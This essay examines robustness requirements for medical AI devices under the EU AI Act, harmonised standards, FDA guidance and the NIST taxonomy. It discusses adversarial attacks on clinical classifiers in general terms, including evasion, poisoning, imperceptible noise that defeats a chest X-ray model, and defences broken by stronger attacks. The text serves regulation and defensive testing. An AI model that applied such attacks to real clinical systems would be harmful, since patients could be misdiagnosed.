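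Article 15 of the AI Act applies to an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to assess the product. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, says a single procedure covers both device law and the AI Act. General chatbots may not be covered, because whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. OpenAI, for example, says that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment.

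The high-risk rules were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 but did not change the wording of Article 15.

Devices already on sale by the new date are largely exempt. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a classifier in July 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting Article 15 unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

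The European Union's amendment also allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including those in Article 15, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements. Existing device law requires a clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale, as Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues note in *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (2026). But a clinical evaluation on ordinary patients tests average performance, so it would be a poor substitute for a test under attack.

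Article 15 may never apply to medical devices in its present form. In December 2025 the European Commission published a proposal, COM(2025) 1023, to revise device law and the AI Act's list of product laws. Under the proposal, the high-risk requirements would cover medical devices only if the Commission adopted a further act applying them, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' analysis, *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee supported removing requirements that appear in both laws, according to a Romanian news report, Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee's position, which is not yet law, is also that the Commission should write separate rules for AI devices.

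### Harmonised standards and ISO/IEC 24029

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but a provider that does so gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it has met the legal requirements the standards cover.

These standards are late. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request in May 2023. The deadline was 30 April 2025, but by November 2025 the bodies expected to finish in early 2026. In July 2026 EU lawmakers gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The law firm COBALT's account of the amendment describes the standards as still under development.

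The ISO/IEC 24029 series contains the main international documents on measuring robustness. Part 1, which CEN and CENELEC have adopted as a European technical report, surveys three approaches for neural networks. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops on altered data, formal methods provide proofs, and empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Part 2 covers formal methods in more detail. A planned Part 3 is expected to cover adversarial attacks and distribution shift.

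Part 1 helps developers choose a type of evidence, but it doesn't make their results comparable. One developer could report accuracy under random noise and another a certified radius, and both could cite Part 1. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, a requirement that, taken literally, no useful model could meet.

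The series also concentrates on neural networks and gives the least guidance on linear models and tree ensembles, whose distance to failure is easiest to compute exactly. Many clinical risk scores are models of these two kinds.

### The criticism that the requirement is too vague

Tamponi and colleagues argue that "robustness" means little until a tester specifies what should stay stable and under which changes. For example, a screening model's sensitivity might need to stay stable when the scanner changes. The right test therefore depends on how the system is used and on the types of data and model. A general standard for every sector can't settle these choices, so providers would have to interpret it themselves and might comply only superficially.

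Two studies of medical image classifiers used similar networks for similar tasks, but their robustness tests had almost nothing in common. One team tested a kidney-cancer model for tissue slides with six kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and reported AUROC and attack success rates. The other trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and measured how much AUROC changed on X-rays from the United States.

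The example shows how much freedom researchers have in choosing a test, but not that each team chose the right one. Tamponi and colleagues treat attacks as a plausible risk for the slides and population differences as the challenge for the X-rays. A hospital would want both models tested for both problems, because the kidney-cancer model could also be used on patients unlike those in its training data, and Finlayson and colleagues reduced a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy to zero with invisible noise.

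As a remedy, they propose general standards that would set shared terms and principles, and standards for each field that would list the relevant changes to the input, their causes and possible defences. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, benchmarks and sandboxes, which are supervised environments for trying out a system. Providers could suggest new methods and share experience there, but their suggestions would only be informative until the standards bodies adopted them.

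This would fit the Commission's request, which allows specifications for particular fields and calls for at least a range of technical options. But a report from the Commission's own research centre favours a small number of general standards, with rules for individual sectors only where strictly necessary. Under that approach, the general standards would still have to be clear enough to guide the choice of tests. Tamponi and colleagues reasonably doubt that one document can be both that general and that clear.

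### FDA guidance and the NIST taxonomy

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether many medical devices can go on sale, published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The draft's examples of security threats to AI include data poisoning and model evasion. It recommends that manufacturers explain in their applications how they have addressed such risks.

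The FDA's separate guidance on device cybersecurity is final, and the agency revised it in June 2025. It recommends threat modelling, penetration testing and fuzz testing, in which testers send a program malformed or unexpected inputs. Guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, but since 2023 US law has required applications for connected devices to include cybersecurity information.

Fuzz testing can crash a program or expose a file-reading bug, but it is unlikely to find an adversarial example, because a scan with faint noise is a valid file and random changes seldom change a model's diagnosis. A manufacturer could therefore complete a thorough conventional security test without learning anything about its model's robust accuracy. Neither guidance document sets a perturbation budget or a minimum accuracy under attack.

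The FDA lets manufacturers agree in advance on a plan for updating a model, so that they can avoid a new application for each version. The plan describes the changes, the retraining and testing procedure, and the likely effects (Kagiyama, Tokodi et al., 2025, *PRIME 2.0*). Retraining changes the model's parameters, so an earlier robustness result doesn't apply to the new version. The testing procedure would need to include a new attack, computed on the updated model.

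NIST's 2025 taxonomy provides terms that the FDA guidance lacks for attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities. Manufacturers can use them to write threat models that others can understand. The taxonomy is not legally binding, and it leaves developers to choose the perturbation budget, the attack and the acceptable result. It puts white-box evasion attacks at budgets of 1/255 and 8/255 in the same category, although a model can do well against one and badly against the other.

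### What researchers report and which tools they use

*PRIME 2.0* is a checklist for reporting studies of AI in cardiovascular imaging, drawn up by an international panel of clinicians and technical experts. Under its robustness items, researchers should test their models across scanners, imaging protocols and institutions, and check performance in different patient groups. No item includes testing with a deliberate attack. Kagiyama and colleagues advise developers to repeat all earlier tests after changing a model, but this won't reveal a vulnerability to attack if the earlier tests didn't include one.

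Published research has a similar gap, since few of the studies that Balendran and colleagues reviewed tested any attacks. Hospitals will find it hard to learn whether a particular product has been tested against attacks. Even after August 2028, Article 15 will require the instructions for use to state the device's accuracy, but not its accuracy under attack.

Developers who do want to run attacks depend on free software that often has no active maintainer. Owotogbe and colleagues found 28 open-source robustness tools and checked them on 21 January 2026. Only five had changes to their main code in the previous 180 days, 22 were inactive, and the owner of the other had archived it. The inactive tools included CleverHans, a well-known attack library with over 6,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

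The median time before a tool became inactive was 40.63 months. The estimated chance that a tool was still active was 92% after one year and 30% after five, and a medical device can easily stay in use for more than five years. An inactive tool may still run correctly, but it won't include newer attacks and may stop working with current machine-learning software. Most of the tools focus on attacks made while a deep network is in use, and they have less support for language models.

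Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording a tool's exact version, its maintenance status and the other software it depends on. These details matter for standards too, because Cinà and colleagues found that the same attack can be much weaker in one software library than in another. A standard that specifies only the name of an attack would therefore still allow a weak test.

### Fixed or context-dependent thresholds

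A fixed threshold might require every image classifier to reach 70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. Manufacturers would know when they had done enough, and notified bodies could reject a weak model without a long argument. Hospitals could compare products, and a vendor couldn't improve its result by choosing an easier attack. Researchers have proposed their own cut-offs, including those in the Security Posture Score and RISED.

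No single number suits every clinical model. A limit on how much each pixel can change has no meaning for blood results or a typed message, and robust accuracy is a poor measure when a disease is rare.

A rule that specifies a fixed attack also goes out of date. Parchmann and colleagues think that the constant development of attacks and defences makes it very hard to keep a diagnostic system compliant. Developers would also train their models against the specified attack. Croce and Hein completely broke one defence that would have passed a rule specifying only the weakest of their attacks on it.

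A fixed threshold is more useful for rejecting models than for approving them, because a model that passes may still fail against a stronger attack.

Context-dependent thresholds suit medicine better than fixed ones because the harm from an error varies so much with how a model is used. A model that clears patients of melanoma without a doctor's review needs very high sensitivity under attack, but one that only decides which scans a radiologist reads first can be allowed more errors, provided the radiologist reads them all soon enough.

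Manufacturers could define the context to suit themselves. For example, one vendor of a mole classifier could declare its camera secure and skip the attacks, while another runs them and reports 60% accuracy under attack. The second vendor's product would look worse even though that vendor had given buyers more information.

Someone other than the manufacturer should set the test conditions before the test. A standard for mole classifiers could specify the allowed changes to the image, the minimum sensitivity under attack, the software version and a date for reviewing these requirements. It could also require an independent tester to design an attack for each model, because no fixed list of attacks can replace this. Writing such a standard for every clinical task would take far more work than setting a single threshold, and the European standards bodies are already late with the general standards.
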